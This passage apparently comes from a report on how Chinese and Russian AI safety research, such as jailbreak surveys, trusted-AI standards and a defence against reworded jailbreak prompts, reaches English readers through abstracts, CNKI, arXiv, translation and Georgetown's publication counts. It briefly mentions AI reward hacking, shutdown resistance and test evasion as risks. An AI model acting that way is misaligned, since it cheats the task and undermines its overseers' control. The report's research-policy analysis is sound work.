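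The institute has drafted a national standard for an FSTEC committee. The draft takes the existing standard for secure software and adds two processes, one for managing training data and one for training models securely. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov hope it will be adopted in 2026, though they call this optimistic. Another Russian standard, *ГОСТ Р 71539-2024* (2024), on the life cycle of AI systems, is adapted from an international one.

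Namiot and Ilyushin, at Moscow State University, are less confident that anyone can test a model's trustworthiness directly. In *On assessing trust in Artificial Intelligence systems*, they argue that almost none of the main risks has a complete solution, and suggest assessing which countermeasures the developers used. This is practical and close to how auditors treat ordinary software, but a developer could adopt every recommended measure and still release a model that simple prompts can jailbreak.

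### What a security programme leaves out

Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov argue that the law should require only what existing technology can do, and that people already ignore proposals with no clear criteria or means of checking. This principle has served the centre well because it favours problems with a definite attacker and a measurable result, such as stolen models, poisoned data and bugs in frameworks. The centre has produced working software for some of them. English-language safety researchers often pay less attention to the frameworks that everyone's models run on.

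The same principle leaves out dangers that nobody can yet measure well. Speakers at the May 2026 forum proposed information security, reliable operation and explainable decisions as the three minimum requirements for trusted AI. These requirements don't cover whether a model has learned the right goal, so a tutoring model that did pupils' homework for them could meet all three.

Basharin left agents and reward hacking for a later version of his method. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Avetisyan wrote in 2024 that human-level AI was a very distant prospect, which would make loss of control a low priority. The Russian plans contain nothing comparable to the warnings about shutdown and test evasion from TC260, the Chinese standards committee. The ministry's newer centres on agents and strong AI could fill part of that gap.

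### Does Russia have an AI safety institute?

Russia has no equivalent of the British AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities. The trusted AI centre builds tools and tests, FSTEC regulates, and the consortium connects them with industry, but none of the three has such testing as a stated task. The consortium is the closest in structure because it combines testing with standards, but it focuses on whether Russian organisations can use AI securely.

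Russia was also not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. It takes part in international work on AI mainly through the United Nations. Neznamov sits on the UN's independent scientific panel on AI. The economy ministry's project office has been preparing Russian centres for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, and it supported their participation in the AI summit in India. At the May forum, Artur Lyukmanov of the foreign ministry said that AI can be trusted only if states, not large companies, are responsible for its security, a position that does not commit Russia to any joint tests.

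Joint research would be difficult in any case. The project office reports that most top conferences restrict Russian scientists. It also blames Russian proposals to require certification of every AI model and to make foreigners wait 70 days for approval to join Russian AI research.

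## How Chinese and Russian work reaches English readers

Researchers who publish in Chinese or Russian journals can reach English readers by writing an English abstract, posting an English version online or choosing a journal that publishes in English. Otherwise, readers depend on a publisher, a newsletter or software to translate the article. The English text available ranges from one paragraph of an article to whole journals.

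Two papers are useful for trying out the routes. One is a Russian article by Alekseevskaia, Khaibullin and Turdakov on training a model to resist reworded questions. The other is a Chinese survey by Cui, Xu and colleagues (2027), *Recent advances in attack and defense approaches of large language models*, written in English for the Beijing-run journal *Frontiers of Computer Science*. The journal has already put the survey online, although its issue is dated 2027.

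### English titles and abstracts

Chinese and Russian journals commonly print an English title, abstract and keywords with an article in the national language. This route covers more articles than any other but gives English readers the least of each one.

The Russian article has an English abstract on Math-Net.Ru that mentions jailbreak attacks. The journal's own site gives an English citation ending in "(In Russ.)" and offers the ten-page article under a Creative Commons licence, but the text is in Russian. Alekseevskaia and colleagues left the success rates out of the abstract, so a reader who doesn't know Russian learns that a defence exists but not how well it worked.

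Citation errors and keyword choices can also make an article harder to find. The English citation in the PDF of Alekseevskaia and colleagues' article gives the journal volume as 5 instead of 37. The article's Russian keyword for jailbreaks literally means "'escape from prison' attacks", so a keyword search for the English word spelled in Russian letters would miss it.

English abstracts of Chinese work are available in large numbers. East View, an American company that distributes CNKI's databases abroad, offers *Academic Reference*, an English-language portal with over 17 million abstracts but only about 2 million full-text articles. Japan has a comparable Japanese-language database, JSTChina. According to a guide from Japan's National Diet Library, it has records and abstracts of about 2.29 million articles from some 770 Chinese journals in science, technology and medicine.

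### Foreign access to CNKI

Readers who want the full text of a Chinese-language article often have to get it from CNKI. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* cites an estimate that CNKI holds 95 percent of academic literature written in Chinese, including more than 8,500 periodicals.

In May 2022 China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into CNKI. On 24 June the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also announced a security review, as Cao (2022) reported in *Cybersecurity review on CNKI underway*. The internet regulator believed CNKI held a large amount of personal information, data on important industries and sensitive information on scientific achievements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Investigation into CNKI*.

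In September 2022, new rules began requiring a security review before anyone sent important or very large sets of data out of China. Han reports in *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* that CNKI's operator cited these rules in a notice to foreign subscribers on 17 March 2023. On 1 April, universities abroad lost access to up to four databases each, and the operator gave no date for their return.

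| Material | From April 2023 | By April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | Open, except some removed over copyright | The same |
| Theses | Suspended | Open |
| Conference papers | Suspended | Open |
| Yearbooks and census data | Suspended | Open |
| Patents | Suspended | Apparently still suspended |

The journals database stayed open throughout, but after the antitrust investigation CNKI withdrew some articles while it checked whether it had the right to distribute them. In a *Joint statement* (2023) with three other groups, the Council on East Asian Libraries also asked CNKI to stop deleting withdrawn items from its indexes, because researchers could no longer learn that the items existed. Some restrictions were older still. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics in San Diego, told Han that CNKI had already embargoed "thousands of articles from foreign users".

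The security review ended in September 2023 with a fine of 50 million yuan, about $6.9 million. Deng reports in *China fines academic research database owner CNKI US$6.9 million* that CNKI had collected users' data without their consent. The data collection had little to do with the scientific achievements the regulator had mentioned when the review began.

Access to CNKI returned in stages. Statistical yearbooks were restored in mid-March 2024, and the University of Toronto's East Asian library described a test of access to some theses, including those in literature and history, in *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*. *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), from CDL, the University of California's digital library, reports that access to theses was fully restored by April. East View's notice from the same month still seems to list patents as suspended.

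The suspension therefore cannot explain why English readers missed the Chinese surveys of jailbreaks. It never applied to journal articles as such, and it had ended for theses by April 2024, a month before the first of the eight surveys appeared. It may have done more harm to research on adversarial examples, since that subject is older and Chinese students could already have written theses on it. Theses also seem a likely place for original experiments in Chinese, which are hard to find in the journals.

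The main obstacle in 2026 is subscription cost. According to the National Diet Library's guide, updated in September, anyone can search CNKI for free but has to pay for the text. The library is the only institution in Japan that subscribes to CNKI's journals database in every field. Wanfang, a rival database that is also free to search, covers more than 8,800 Chinese journals.

Universities often buy CNKI's theses by subject. East View advertises more than 5.6 million master's theses in *China Master's Theses*, including engineering theses. But when access returned in 2024 after the suspension, the California Digital Library listed the University of California as having only series F, G, H and J, which cover the humanities, social sciences and economics. The university had not bought series I, which includes computing, so computer scientists at Berkeley did not gain access to theses on adversarial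 examples.

### Preprints in English

Authors can bypass translators by releasing their own English version, a practice known as parallel publication. In computing, they usually post it on arXiv, a free preprint server. arXiv used to accept papers in other languages with an English abstract, but since 11 February 2026 it has required either a paper in English or a full English translation.

Free translation software was the deciding factor in arXiv's language rule, according to Physics Today (2026). The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback. *ArXiv's latest language policy & governance* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Najib Idrissi, called the rule a "soft ban" on scientific publishing in other languages.

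The rule affects few papers, roughly 200 a month across all subjects and languages. The server receives more than 20,000 submissions a month, and about 1 percent are not in English, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*. Cui and colleagues could post their survey as it stands. Alekseevskaia and colleagues would first have to translate their ten-page article, and might decide it was not worth the trouble, since the Russian version already counts towards their institute's output.

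When researchers write both versions, the English one can be better. Ji, Qiu and colleagues' Chinese conference paper on alignment is shorter than their English survey, so someone who reads only English misses little, and less than someone who reads only Chinese.

Legal and policy scholars can also no longer post non-English papers on SSRN, a preprint server popular in the social sciences. SSRN stopped accepting them on 1 December 2025, even with an English title and abstract, according to its help page *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?* (2026). It attributed the change to a rise in submissions and problems with research integrity. A Chinese law professor with an article on aligning AI with tax law now has to translate the whole article before posting it there.

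### English-language journals run from China

Articles in these journals reach foreign readers in full, in the authors' own English. For the survey by Cui and colleagues, readers find an English abstract, a long reference list and a link to a PDF, though the prompt to log in and read the full text is in Chinese. The journal files the survey under "Information Security" and the authors' keywords include "safety", so readers looking for either may find it.

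The survey focuses particularly on studies from late 2023 and 2024. Some of the attacks and defences it describes will be more than three years old by its issue date. Most of the works it cites are in English, so a specialist abroad could have read them when they came out. The survey is therefore more useful as an orderly introduction than as a source of new findings from China.

These journals also let Chinese authors choose their own English for 安全, which can mean either safety or security, so that a translator doesn't have to guess. In *On large language models safety, security, and privacy*, a survey published in *Journal of Electronic Science and Technology*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) complained that earlier work had often confused safety with security, and they defined safety, security and privacy separately.

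An article published in English may still get little notice abroad. The journal's website lists 5,018 visits and no citations for the article by Zhang and colleagues, although such counters often miss citations made elsewhere. Some Chinese journals are also changing their foreign distributors. Springer Nature, which published *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering* jointly with Zhejiang University Press, includes the journal in *Cessations and transfers*, its list of journals that are closing or moving.

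### Cover-to-cover translation from Russian

In cover-to-cover translation, a publisher translates every article in a journal rather than selecting those that might interest foreign readers. The practice dates from the Cold War. Soviet science grew fast after 1945, and in the 1950s and 1960s publishers abroad began issuing leading Soviet journals in English, in whole or in part. Mikhail Rogov, who edits a Russian geology journal, says in T-invariant's *The End of a 35-Year Partnership* that print runs were small but the business was profitable.

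From 1992, a joint company owned by the Russian Academy of Sciences, its publishing house Nauka and the American firm Pleiades Publishing translated the Academy's journals into English. Pleiades later took over the translations, and Springer Nature sold them to universities in large packages with its other journals. Rogov thought the translations were mediocre but prompt, and they often came out before the Russian originals.

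The 2022 overview of trusted AI by Turdakov and colleagues appeared in Russian in the Academy's *Doklady* (six pages) and, the same year, in English in a supplement to *Doklady Mathematics* (five pages). English readers can therefore see the whole research programme, not just the abstract.

The English editions gradually stopped being copies of the Russian ones. Springer required its journals to be international, so they accepted papers from countries such as China, India and Iran, and these papers made up as much as half the articles in some titles. The Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, ended its agreements with Pleiades in 2022 and began publishing its own English versions. Pleiades kept using the same English titles, but with different articles and new editorial boards. In August 2025 a Moscow appeal court upheld a ruling that awarded the institute more than 180 million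 roubles in compensation. Rogov points out that international databases still index the Pleiades editions.

Pleiades has told 108 of the Academy's journals that it will stop publishing them in English on 1 January 2027. It accused Nauka, the Academy's sole publisher since 2024, of repeatedly breaking the licence agreements. But Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Academy, told T-invariant that the main reason was that Springer wanted half of the articles to be open access, with authors paying the fees. He thought this unrealistic for journals with mostly Russian authors.

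Springer Nature lists about 180 Pleiades titles, because its list also includes journals from other owners, such as Moscow State University. The titles include *Doklady Mathematics*, *Programming and Computer Software* and *Pattern Recognition and Image Analysis*. The next overview from the trusted AI centre will probably have to reach English readers some other way.

Jailbreak research is less affected because none of the five journals that publish much of the Russian work on attacks is on the list. Alekseevskaia and colleagues' article, for example, would not have had an English edition through this route anyway. Several authors in those journals also already write in English.

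### What translators select

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, and Concordia AI translate or summarise selected Chinese documents, mainly ones that matter to people who follow Chinese policy and industry. The table sorts twelve consecutive issues of ChinAI, from March to June 2026, and twelve consecutive posts by Concordia AI, from May to October, by the main subject of their titles.

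| Main subject | ChinAI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and the AI industry | 6 | 0 |
| Government policy, diplomacy and society | 2 | 6 |
| The World AI Conference | 0 | 3 |
| Safety tests | 1 | 2 |
| Overview of Chinese safety research | 0 | 1 |
| Round-ups and a look back at the newsletter's year | 3 | 0 |
| An article from a technical journal | 0 | 0 |

Posts in Concordia AI's newsletter can contain technical material that isn't clear from their titles. A post on talks between China and the United States, for instance, also covers how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking by agents. The newsletter regularly summarises research papers too, but many of them, such as the preprint on 14,400 simulated crises, were already in English, so it directs readers to them without needing to translate them.

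Ding lists several Chinese articles in a round-up issue and lets subscribers vote for the one they want translated in full, though he chooses other translations himself. In March, they chose an announcement of CAICT's 2026 safety tests, but it had few details, so Ding translated CAICT's 40-page safety report from the previous November instead. His other sources are often technology news sites such as Leiphone, whose review of China's computing industry he translated in *China's Compute Year in Review*.

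Some technical research reaches English readers inside these documents. Peking University researchers found that certain inputs could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly. A Chinese cybersecurity site covered the finding, and Ding passed it on with the CAICT report. The newsletter's readers got a few sentences about the flaw, without the evidence a developer would need to check it.

Relying on one translator is risky. Ding wrote in an earlier issue that CAICT's tests were narrowing to hallucination, then corrected himself after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed. Few English readers could have caught the mistake if he hadn't.

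CSET mainly translates official texts. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists two recent CSET translations, a draft policy on training data for industry and a plan for using AI in education. CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, is also the sole author of its glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese terms, which has been publicly searchable since December 2024. ETO acknowledges that he is not an expert in most of the technical fields covered and that many entries are tentative.

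The glossary takes its terms from documents that CSET chose to translate, so a term that appears only in journal articles will not get in unless CSET translates one of them. Murphy normally keeps an organisation's official English name but makes exceptions for misleading ones. For example, he prefers "Central Propaganda Department" to the official "Central Publicity Department". A translator who follows the normal rule would write "China AI Safety and Development Association", even though the body's Chinese name puts development before safety and includes the word "network".

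The translators' preference for government standards over jailbreak surveys makes sense for their readers. A standard can determine whether a company may launch a model, while a survey mostly describes English papers. But an engineer who wants to know how a Chinese team tested a filter learns little from a policy newsletter. Neither of the two papers is likely to appear in ChinAI or Concordia AI's newsletter, because one is already in English and the other is Russian.

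### Machine translation

Readers can use machine translation on any article they can find and open. ChinaXiv Translations saves them from having to request one: according to its *Help & FAQ*, it collects new papers every day from ChinaXiv, a Chinese preprint server, and translates them automatically. The project advises readers to check the translation against the original, which is difficult for those who don't read Chinese. Because it covers preprints, it includes an article from *Journal of Software* only if its authors also posted it on ChinaXiv.

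Nauka has tried machine translation on a larger scale. In December 2024 its then director, Nikolai Fedoseenkov, told the Academy's leaders that Nauka's platform could translate an article in 2 to 2.5 minutes. Scientists complained about the quality. Rogov told T-invariant that the translations were worse than those from Pleiades and that no editor seemed to have worked on them. He said that in 2024 and 2025 authors received Nauka's machine translations for approval months after Pleiades had published the same articles in English. Nauka also had almost no way of distributing its translations.

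In June 2026 the Academy's president, Gennady Krasnikov, promised English versions of all the material on its national journal platform, according to Kondrateva's *К базе научных журналов РЦНИ подключились более 300 тысяч исследователей* ("More Than 300,000 Researchers Join the RCSI Journal Database"). These will help foreign readers only if the Academy also gives them access. In late 2024 the platform's articles opened only on computers at subscribing Russian organisations, and Rogov said in 2026 that colleagues abroad still could not download them.

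Most of the evidence on how well machines translate technical Chinese and Russian is opinion of this kind. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that in its experience AI translation was "good but not good enough", according to Slashdot. The same summary mentions research that found language models inconsistent at translating. None of this shows how often machine translation introduces errors into the methods or results of AI safety articles. Wijers's remark and the complaints about Nauka also predate the latest models, which may well do better.

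The tables of success rates in the Russian jailbreak article should be almost unchanged by translation, since they are mostly numbers and model names. The title is riskier, because "based on paraphrasing" could be attached to the defence instead of the attack. A literal translation of the keyword for jailbreaks would be odd but harmless. A faithful translation would reproduce the mistake in the printed formula.

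Readers of a machine translation cannot easily tell whether a mistake comes from the software or the original. Jiang and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation is garbled in the original Chinese, but an English reader who saw it in machine translation would probably blame the software. To check, the reader would have to find the 2023 paper that introduced the idea, which in this case is in English.

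## How much is counted and cited in English

An article with an English abstract, or even a full translation, can still be missing from the figures people use to compare countries' research. Many of those figures come from the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million publication records that CSET and ETO maintain at Georgetown University. In the corpus, the United States has published the most AI safety research, China comes second and Russia is outside the top ten. The corpus covers Chinese journals poorly, which makes the American lead less certain, though missing journals probably don't explain all of it.

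### How Georgetown counts a safety article

ETO publishes the counts in its Research Almanac, a website of charts and tables. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, the figures cover only research with an English title or abstract. An article has to meet four conditions to count as AI safety research:

1. At least one of the corpus's five sources has a record of it. These are arXiv, The Lens, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.
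2. The record includes an English title or abstract.
3. A classifier, a program that sorts articles from their titles and abstracts, labels it as AI research.
4. A second classifier labels it as AI safety research.

The article then counts for every country where at least one author's institution is based. A paper by one author at Tsinghua and three at Berkeley adds one to the Chinese total and one to the American total.

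The first classifier was trained on arXiv papers, which have subject labels chosen by their authors and corrected by editors. arXiv had no label for AI safety, so the staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled them by hand, as ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus explains. Other Georgetown researchers used the same definition to label 256 of these again, and their labels matched the originals 75 percent of the time, differing on roughly 64 articles.

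ETO then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which look for particular words, phrases or dates, and used them to give rough labels to a larger set of articles. The second classifier learned from those rough labels. In a test against the hand-labelled articles, 73.1 percent of the ones it marked as safety research really were (its precision), and it found 79.8 percent of all the safety research there was to find (its recall). These two figures give a rough correction for any total:

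true number ≈ number marked × precision / recall

For the United States this gives 11,829 × 0.731 / 0.798, or about 10,800 articles, and for China about 6,200 instead of 6,772. The two kinds of error largely cancel out, and the ratio between the countries stays the same.

The correction assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for both countries, which ETO has not shown. An abstract translated from Chinese or Russian may have "security" or "trusted" where an American author would write "safety". The classifier might still recognise such an article from terms like "explainable AI", but about half the records in the corpus have no abstract, and for those it can use only the title.

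### The figures for 2019–2024

The first, third and fourth columns of figures come from ETO. "Top-cited" articles are the tenth of each year's articles with the most citations.

| Country | Safety articles | Share that are top-cited | Top-cited articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 13.9% | 1,643 | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 13.5% | 916 | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 10.2% | 264 | 32.3 |
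| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 12.7% | 313 | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4.3% | 100 | 13.0 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 19.4% | 230 | 50.9 |

The United States has 75 percent more articles than China, but a Chinese article is almost as likely as an American one to be top-cited. American articles average more citations overall, partly because the top-cited ones average 235 citations each, compared with 172 for the Chinese ones. Tsinghua University has more top-cited safety articles than any other organisation. These figures cover only the Chinese research in the corpus, which is probably the part that English readers find most easily.

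Japan ranks tenth with 931 articles. Russia is not in the top ten, so it has at most that many and possibly far fewer. According to CSET, Russian scientists published six times as many English-language papers in AI-related fields in 2018 as in 2010, but that growth came before the war and the loss of access to foreign conferences.

National totals are also generally too low because some records don't show where the authors work. The American share of 21 percent implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, but the top ten countries together have fewer than 32,000, even with co-authored articles counted more than once. To account for the rest, at least 25 more countries would each need as many articles as Japan. It is much more likely that thousands of articles have no country attached.

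Comparing one release of the Almanac with another is riskier still. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, 30 percent of them with American authors. That is about 13,500 American articles, but the newer release has only 11,829 for a later period of the same length. Annual American output rose 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, so the drop must come from a change in the data. The most likely reason is ETO's October 2025 update to its sources and its method for identifying institutions.

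### Language or missing journals?

ETO says the Almanac leaves out articles with no English text because Chinese policies had made Chinese-language publication data hard to get and the corpus had relatively few Chinese publications left.

A paper written in another language still meets the "English-language" condition if it has an English title. The Chinese survey of jailbreaks by Li Nan and colleagues therefore meets it, as does the Russian article on defending a model against reworded questions. If either is missing from the corpus, the usual reason would be that none of the five sources has a record of it.

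*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) used an older version of Georgetown's corpus that still included CNKI, the Chinese database. A search of titles and abstracts for AI terms in English and Chinese found about 2.49 million publications. Of these, 96 percent had English text and 26 percent had Chinese text, so at least 22 percent had both.

About 650,000 AI publications in the collection had some Chinese text. The English rule would have removed at most 4 percent of the whole collection, or roughly 100,000 publications. At least about 85 percent of the publications with Chinese text therefore also had an English title or abstract. Many of the 650,000 would have been at risk of going missing once Georgetown lost CNKI as a source. For AI research, the loss of CNKI probably matters much more than the language rule.

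The 85 percent figure may be somewhat too high. The search used 104 English terms and only 35 Chinese ones, so a record with an English abstract had more chances to match. The collection also left out publications with no citation links to others, which may have removed obscure Chinese articles. The figures cover AI in general, because nobody at Georgetown has published the same breakdown for safety.

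Some gaps are due to publication dates rather than language or sources. Six of the eight Chinese surveys of jailbreaks came out in 2025 or 2026, and the Russian defence article came out in 2025, too late for figures that end in 2024. ETO also warns that the latest two years in the corpus may be materially incomplete at any given time, so a field that has recently become popular in national journals will look smaller than it is.

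### Counts with and without CNKI

Georgetown's coverage of Chinese publications was once much better, because CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* drew on CNKI as well as five mainly English sources. The classifier for AI worked only on English text, so CSET added a list of English and Chinese key phrases to catch Chinese papers. To count all Chinese safety research, ETO would therefore need both renewed access to CNKI and a way to identify safety articles that have no English text, which its present classifier can't do.

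*Counting AI Research*, a 2022 data brief by Daniel Chou of CSET, compares counts of AI research with and without CNKI. It starts from the premise that adding a large Chinese-language source can change the result of a comparison between countries. Chou's supplement on researchers with links to the army and police shows how large the effect can be.

For the supplement, CSET looked at seven universities that the industry ministry runs and that work on technology of interest to the army. In 2018 they had 3,781 AI publications in CNKI and 3,802 elsewhere. Someone without access to CNKI could have missed half of their output, or perhaps a little less, since some of the CNKI publications may also have been in another source.

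The effect of counting only English publications varies widely between institutions. CSET had found earlier that 93 percent of published AI research by China's security forces was in Chinese, so such a count would include only 7 of every 100 papers. Two military bodies that CSET considered important for AI had no AI publications outside CNKI between 2010 and 2020. Civilian universities also use CNKI heavily, and Tsinghua alone had more than 1,600 AI publications there in 2020.

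China would need 5,057 more AI safety articles than the Almanac counts, an increase of 75 percent, to pass the United States. If Chinese safety research were divided the way the seven universities' AI research was in 2018, adding CNKI would double China's count to about 13,500 and put it first.

That division is probably too generous. CSET's AI publications include applications of AI, which may suit Chinese journals better than safety research does. The seven universities also have closer ties to the military than most, and 2018 was the first year in which they published more outside CNKI than in it. The Almanac's count of all AI research has the same gaps, yet China leads that count, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The missing journals can explain why China leads in AI but trails in AI safety only if Chinese safety researchers use those journals much more than other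 Chinese AI researchers do. The university rules that reward conference papers apply to both groups.

### Rankings that depend on the method

Even two analyses from Georgetown differ on which country leads in highly cited AI research. ETO reports that the United States comes first, while CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* finds that China's share overtook the American share in 2016. CSET used the version of the corpus that includes CNKI, and it may have ranked papers by citations within a different set.

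CSET also compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. For 2018–2022, CSET found the United States ahead in highly cited research on machine learning and on language processing. The institute found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in language processing. The two teams used different sources and ways of finding relevant papers. Both looked at the most-cited tenth of papers, but CSET ranked papers within subject fields, while the institute ranked them within the technology areas it studied.

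Counts of AI papers by country differ in how they credit joint papers. For a paper with one author at Tsinghua and three at Berkeley, CSET would give each country a full point, while dividing one point among the authors would give China 0.25 and the United States 0.75. The difference matters because joint work is common. In 2021, 28 percent of highly cited AI papers with American authors also had Chinese authors.

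### A change of wording at Our World in Data

Many people see Georgetown's figures on other websites, where the caveats may be shorter or out of date. In October 2025, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described the figures as covering "English- and Chinese-language scholarly publications", including books and theses. The description was unchanged on 17 April 2026.

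Ten days later, Our World in Data updated the page. According to *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), the data cover only articles with an English title or abstract, and many Chinese journals are missing from the sources. The new description mentions preprints and working papers but no longer mentions books or theses.

The old wording was probably out of date well before then. ETO had written in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the Almanac omitted articles published only in Chinese, and the corpus had changed its sources in November 2023. A reader of the October 2025 page would reasonably have assumed that the Chinese total included an article in *Journal of Software*. The new page corrects that, but if China's total in the new series differs from previously saved figures, the difference may be due to a change in coverage rather than in the amount of research.

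### Concordia AI's monthly count

Concordia AI keeps a separate, much narrower database. EconoTimes, reporting on the organisation's July 2026 survey, gives about 36 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, an increase of 58 percent. The 2024 edition of the survey, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that.

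Comparing two months can mislead. If papers appear independently, a month that should have 36 will often have six more or six fewer by chance. Conference deadlines increase the variation because many authors post their preprints around the same time. The difference of 21 papers is too large to be chance alone, and the earlier figures also show growth, but the true growth rate could easily be 40 or 80 percent.

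According to the 2024 edition, the database includes only papers and preprints that have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and concern frontier models, which mostly means large general-purpose models and AI models for science. Concordia AI accepted that this would exclude many safety papers on smaller models. For example, the database would omit a paper on a new defence for an image classifier, although Georgetown's figures could include it.

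Georgetown's Almanac averages about 1,130 Chinese safety articles a year for 2019–2024, while Concordia AI's 15 papers a month would make 180 a year. Neither number is wrong. Concordia AI's is better for judging whether Chinese researchers are working on dangers from the most capable models, while Georgetown's gives a better idea of how many people work on robustness, bias and explainability of any kind.

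The published summary of Concordia AI's rules doesn't mention language. Li Nan and colleagues' survey seems to qualify, since it has Chinese authors and covers jailbreaks of large language models. But the best-known entries, such as SALAD-Bench, are English papers, and the method relies heavily on preprints, which Chinese authors in this field usually post in English, so the count probably includes few Chinese-language journal articles, if any. If so, the rise from 36 to 57 mostly reflects what Chinese researchers publish in English, and publication in national journals could have grown faster, more slowly or not at all in the same period.

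### What citation counts leave out

Citations are better evidence of what people use than article counts, which show only what is available. The Almanac gives citations per article but doesn't sort them by language, so it doesn't show how often English-language articles cite work in Chinese or Russian.

The corpus would miss many of those citations anyway. Georgetown's sources extract the references from each article, and ETO counts a citation only if both the citing article and the cited one have records in the corpus. If none of the sources had the 2025 survey by Jiang and colleagues, for example, an English paper that cites it would add nothing to any Chinese total. The survey's own references, nearly all to works in English, would also go uncounted. The gap in Chinese journals therefore also hides how much Chinese researchers use English-language research.

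Several CSET analyses drop every publication that has no citation link to another publication in the corpus. These analyses would omit a Chinese article if no source had extracted its references and the only articles that cited it were missing from the corpus.

Chinese papers seem to get many more citations when they have foreign co-authors. Across all fields, CSET found that 33 percent of China's publications with foreign co-authors were highly cited in 2010–2022, compared with 10 percent of those without. Some of this gap must be due to readership, since a co-author in Berkeley has colleagues who will hear about the paper. Joint papers are also more likely to be in English, and researchers with foreign partners may be stronger to begin with, but the figures can't separate these causes.

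A more direct test would be to record the language of each reference in an English-language work. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, would be a good place to start because it is meant to represent the field worldwide. Surveys of jailbreaks would be a useful comparison, ideally one by authors in China, who can read research in both Chinese and English, and one by authors elsewhere.

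English surveys probably cite very few papers in Chinese. In the two Chinese surveys whose references are broken down by language, only 3 of 324 entries are in Chinese, even though both surveys were written in Chinese for a Chinese journal. At the same rate, an English survey with 200 references would have about two in Chinese, and would have none about 16 percent of the time by chance (0.991^200 ≈ 0.16). A survey with no references in Chinese is therefore weak evidence that its authors ignore Chinese work more than Chinese authors do. A report with 1,000 references and none in Chinese would be strong evidence, because at that rate it should have about nine.

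With totals this small, a few mistakes in classifying references could change the result. Five kinds of mistake are especially likely:

| Problem | Example | Effect on the count of national-language items |
|---|---|---|
| A translated title with no note of the original language | A Chinese survey listed only under its English title | Too low |
| Publication in two languages | The Russian trusted AI overview, cited from *Doklady Mathematics* | Too low, if the aim is to measure use of Russian research |
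| An English article in a national journal | The *Computer Optics* survey of adversarial examples | Too high, if the counter goes by the journal's name |
| Wrong details in the reference | The Russian defence article, cited as volume 5 instead of 37 | Too low, if software does the matching |
| Two languages in one document | TC260's risk framework, with its own English translation | Could go either way |

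A person checking by hand can avoid most of these mistakes by opening each doubtful item, which is manageable for a list of 200. For the second and last rows, they also have to decide in advance whether to count by the language people read or by the country the research came from. For example, a reader in London who cites the English half of TC260's framework has used a Chinese institution's work without reading any Chinese.

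## What English-language readers miss and how much it matters

English-only readers could miss a technical result in a Chinese or Russian journal, a set of test questions for Chinese or Russian users, or a document explaining what officials there consider dangerous. They could also misjudge how much work each country puts into AI safety. The technical losses look small so far. The other losses are larger, but often because organisations keep information to themselves or because few people read what is already in English.

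### Technical results

There is a good case that English-language readers miss little research on attacks and defences, because leading Chinese groups release their main experiments in English. Xingjun Ma and colleagues tested four American models and three Chinese ones on text and images in *Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026). Shanghai AI Lab assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a study of about 100 pages. *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*, an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, describes the study's findings as similar to those of Western laboratories.

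Many articles in national journals survey research that first appeared in English. Translating the Chinese surveys of jailbreaks would mostly give English readers summaries of papers they can already read.

This argument is partly circular, though, because foreign readers decide which Chinese groups are "leading" largely from their English papers. They would overlook a good group that published only in Chinese. In Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023), Hermann Aubié of the University of Turku called CNKI perhaps the only place to find articles by fine scholars at obscure provincial institutions. He works on East Asia, and his point may apply less to computer scientists, who can more easily post preprints in English. But one of the eight Chinese surveys of jailbreaks comes from Inner Mongolia University of Technology, so at least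 one such institution works on the subject.

A single missed result can also matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* that the structure of a Nobel Prize-winning malaria drug first appeared in Chinese, as did many of the earliest papers on COVID-19.

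The known losses in AI safety are much smaller. The clearest example is the Russian article on a defence against reworded questions, which leaves the results out of its English abstract. There are doubts about how Alekseevskaia and colleagues tested the defence, so a developer who never saw the article missed an idea worth trying rather than a proven defence.

A result is a loss to English readers only if it is new, sound and unavailable in English. Suppose Chinese and Russian journals publish 200 articles a year on attacks and defences, of which 40 report a new experiment and 20 of those are sound. English readers would miss two results a year if English-speaking researchers independently reached 18 of the 20, and ten if they reached only half. Nobody has measured these shares, so the true number could be well outside this range.

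### Tests for Chinese and Russian users

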